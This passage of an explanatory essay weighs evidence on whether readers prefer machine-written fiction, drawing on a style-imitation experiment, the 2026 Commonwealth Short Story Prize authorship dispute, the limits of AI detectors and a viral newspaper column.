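| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If readers choose the machine 58 times in 100, its odds are 58/42 = 1.38 and the human's are 42/58 = 0.72. The ratio of the two is about 1.9, close to the 1.87 that the paper reports for the trained writers' judgements of quality after fine-tuning. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation. For example, if the odds ratio is 0.13, the machine's odds are its square root, 0.36, and its share of choices is 0.36/1.36, or about 27 per cent.

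The results for prompted models fit Joseph's remark well. The trained writers preferred the human passage almost three times out of four, while the general readers leaned towards the machine's. After fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the machine's passage 58 per cent of the time. The margin of error runs from about 52 to 63 per cent, so this slight preference was probably not due to chance. Some of these writers have since signed contracts with major publishers, so preferring machine prose is a poor sign that a reader is uncreative. However, the judges had to choose one passage from each pair, and someone who chose the machine's may not have been impressed by either.

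A weaker version of the remark still holds, because general readers favoured the machine more than trained writers did on both questions and in both conditions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons judges gave. General readers often praised a passage because it flowed or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Trained writers discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether a passage justified its tone. They also agreed with each other far more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on quality after the model was fine-tuned was 0.67, against 0.12 for general readers.

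Chakrabarty later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them which passages they had chosen. One, who had thought she was better at spotting AI writing, was "pretty horrified". Another worried about having rewarded readability over something more unusual. That worry gives Joseph some support, since a hurried reader may mistake smoothness for quality, but it came from a trained writer.

### What the passages leave out

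The outlines in the instructions came from real passages. The one for Ottessa Moshfegh described a narrator who repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and admires a falling woman who resembles her lost friend. Moshfegh had already invented the situation and its disturbing emotion, so the people and the models only had to write the sentences.

This is still a serious test of Chiang's argument that small choices of wording matter as much as large ones. The fine-tuned models made those small choices well enough to beat trained writers, which is hard to explain if a program can only produce bland or clumsy imitations. Chiang could reply that a good imitation is still derivative. The comparison favoured the fine-tuned models in one respect, because they had trained on an author's complete works while the instructions gave the human writers 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating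 someone else's voice, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer the machine to Moshfegh, or to the same writers working on their own stories.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that such short passages may not reflect plot, character development or structure. Their paper reports the same experiment with an earlier count of 131 general readers, so it is not a replication. The closest thing to a replication is a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite to support their results. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54 per cent preferred the machine's. But these readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI, and the quiz also used passages rather than whole books.

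Evidence on longer fiction is weaker. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool, lists writers' complaints about machine stories, including repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable endings. Those complaints come from research published in 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked at sales instead. They ran the AI detector Pangram over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed AI use. Books with more than a quarter of their text attributed to AI by Pangram made up 20 per cent of the titles, but only 12.1 per cent of sales around publication and 10 per cent of the top-selling 5 per cent. Their share of all sales nevertheless rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by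 mid-2026.

These figures suggest that many people will buy and read a long book written partly by a machine. They are weaker evidence of quality, because price, cover and genre also affect sales. They also depend on the detector being right. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) describes what happened when *The Atlantic* named H. M. Wolfe's novel *Daggermouth* as one of the books flagged in the study. Wolfe denies using AI, and the magazine conceded that it had no definitive proof. Fans defended the book on TikTok, and one said only a human could have written it. Like Joseph, that fan assumed that a good reader can feel the difference between human and machine writing.

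### The Commonwealth prize: the allegation

In May 2026 the London-based Commonwealth Foundation named Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, the Caribbean winner of its Short Story Prize. His story, "The Serpent in the Grove", is about a man who tries to kill his wife and fails. The regional judge, the Jamaican writer Sharma Taylor, called its language "sublime". The literary magazine *Granta* published it online with the other regional winners.

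On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, wrote on Bluesky that a "100% AI generated story" appeared to have won. He called it "a Turing Test of sorts". According to Lit Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI*, Mollick had a hunch about the story and checked it with Pangram. Other readers pointed to the style. Lovelace reports in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* that the researcher Nabeel Qureshi found "not x, but y" sentences everywhere. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan listed strange pairings of verbs and nouns, compressed aphorisms and parable in place of incident. He also acknowledged that Nazir might have written the story, since formulaic fiction had won prizes before.

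Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led the imitation experiment, was certain that a machine had written the story. He searched for its phrases online and, in *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing*, suggested that a model had picked them up from fan fiction and other websites. He traced "the air sweet with cane and forgetting" to a television review about an elderly relative who needs a walking cane. Readers replied that the cane in a Trinidadian story is sugar cane. Another reader said that many of the matching phrases were ordinary and asked to see the same search on a piece from 2020. Without that comparison, the matches are weak evidence, because human writers also reuse phrases they have read.

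*Granta* asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether AI had written the story. In a statement, the magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), quoted Claude's answer that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few oddly specific passages might form a "human core". A chatbot's answer is even weaker evidence than a detector's score, since nobody had measured how often Claude gives the same answer about stories written by people. Rausing wrote that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", and that perhaps nobody would ever know. She also said that *Granta*'s editors had no part in choosing the winners.

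### The replies and the finding

Nazir said the story was his own. On LinkedIn he argued that detectors raise false alarms over "highly polished human prose". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports his explanation that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates with speech-to-text software and makes few edits by keyboard. He later said he had written six or seven drafts, often on his phone, refining each line before moving on. Critics noticed that his publicity photograph looked artificial. According to UnHerd (2026), he admitted that AI had altered the picture, but that is no evidence about how he wrote the story.

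The foundation first said it had to operate on trust until AI could be reliably detected. It then reviewed the winning stories. On 22 June its director-general, Razmi Farook, announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, says that the foundation spoke in detail with all five regional winners and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not run a detector, because of concerns about ownership and consent over unpublished work. That reason is hard to follow for these five stories, because *Granta* had already put them online.

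On 30 June the foundation named Nazir the overall winner, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. Some critics remain unconvinced. Farook's statement describes the drafts without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check them, and the foundation had an interest in defending its choice. But the foundation examined how the stories had developed, which none of the public accusers had done, so its finding is better evidence about authorship than a resemblance to chatbot prose.

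If the finding is right, the judges admired a human story, so the dispute doesn't refute Joseph, and several people who study or write fiction mistook a man's prose for a machine's. If it is wrong, at least seven readers, including a panel of literary experts, chose a machine-written story from 7,806 entries, which would count against Joseph's remark about admirers.

Writers also disagree about whether the story is any good, which is a separate question from whether AI wrote it. Marlon James, the Jamaican winner of the Booker Prize, told people to forget AI and look at the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." Sanjana Ramachandran's *Should we leave writing to AI?* (ThePrint, 2026) calls the story bad "in the original way writing is bad", because it imitates an idea of literary fiction. Louise Doughty, the novelist who chaired the judges, called the story original and deeply moving.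 The judges' taste would therefore be open to criticism whoever wrote the story.

### What a detector can establish

In the imitation experiment, the researchers also tested Pangram on text whose origin they knew. It labelled 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written and none of the human ones, but it detected only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages. A second detector, GPTZero, detected none of the fine-tuned passages. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since someone who fine-tunes a model will probably escape detection.

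A high score is more informative, but its meaning depends on how common cheating is. Matthan (2026), in *What does it mean if AI can write as well as humans?*, predicted that editors and juries would respond to the Nazir affair by putting every submission through a detector. He warned that because detectors are probabilistic, they would probably flag some human writing too. If 1 per cent of the 7,806 entrants had used AI, and a detector was right 99 per cent of the time for both human and machine stories, it would catch about 77 of the 78 machine stories. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 7,728, which is another 77, so half of the accused writers would be innocent.

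If 5 per cent of entrants had used AI, about one accused writer in six would be innocent. A score also means more when there was already good reason to suspect the story, as Mollick thought there was. But he and the software may have responded to the same features of style, in which case his suspicion and the score shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, a serious concern for a prize that draws entries from across the Commonwealth. But Kejera reports that when someone ran Pangram on all the winners since 2012, it flagged only three writers' stories. Most of those winners wrote before ChatGPT existed, so a detector that regularly mistook such prose for a machine's should have flagged many more. The check suggests that false alarms on prize stories are uncommon,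 but it can't show whether Nazir's story was falsely flagged.

Drafts and interviews may become the usual way for writers to defend themselves against claims that they used AI. In November 2026 the Caine Prize, an award for African short fiction, confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as its winner after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026).

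### The column about friendship

During the prize dispute, a column about the "quiet grief of adult friendship" spread through Indian social media. It had appeared on the website of *The Times of India* under the name of a man whose biography describes him as a police officer. People on X praised its beauty, and others shared it on WhatsApp and talked about getting back in touch with old friends. Then someone posted a screenshot of an AI detector's result that read "100% of this text is AI generated".

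The figure is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, so 100 per cent does not mean that the software is certain. A screenshot also can't show how the text was written. In *Your favourite viral column might have been written by AI. Now what?*, an article for Newslaundry, Aravind says that neither the columnist nor the newspaper had confirmed any use of AI, and that both might have little incentive to do so. She found phrasing and rhythms that reminded her of ChatGPT in this column and some of his others, but declined to treat the resemblance as proof.

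Some people on X blamed the column's success on readers who don't know good writing, much as Joseph does. Aravind suggests that its admirers may not have read enough AI prose to recognise its patterns. Even someone who knows novels well could lack that experience. She also points out that tastes differ and asks who gets to decide that the admirers are wrong.

The admirers of the column were judging something different from the prize jury or the readers in the experiment.

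| Case | Who judged | What they knew about the source | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation experiment | 28 trained writers and 516 general readers | Nothing, though the researchers knew | Quality and likeness of style in short passages |
| Commonwealth prize | At least seven readers for each winning story | They had a writer's assurance that the work was original | The merit of a complete story |
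| Newspaper column | Anyone who came across it online | They saw a police officer's name on it | Whether it moved them enough to share it |

Only the experiment directly tests whether creative people can prefer machine prose, because it is the only case in which anyone knew for certain which texts were machine-written. The column's success is evidence of popularity. Even if a machine wrote every word, the column's readers believed they were hearing about a man's own friendships, and some might have felt cheated if they had known. One reader who learned of the detector's result did not mind, replying that if a piece was resonant, its authorship was "only slightly of interest to me".

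If many readers agree with him, columnists who write about common feelings are in a weak position. A newspaper can fill their space cheaply, and the police officer had already published 14 other columns on the same website in 11 months, however he wrote them. Aravind wonders whether writing labelled "hand-written by human" might one day sell for more. Her question can't be answered from these three cases, because nobody labelled the machine prose before asking people to choose it.

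Even a recognisable style like Joseph's can be copied. In the experiment, fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81, and the models did about as well for authors with smaller bodies of work as for those with larger ones. A newspaper with an archive of Joseph's columns could try the same thing, but it would still have to give the model an outline, as the researchers did, and the outline for a Joseph column would have to contain the theory.
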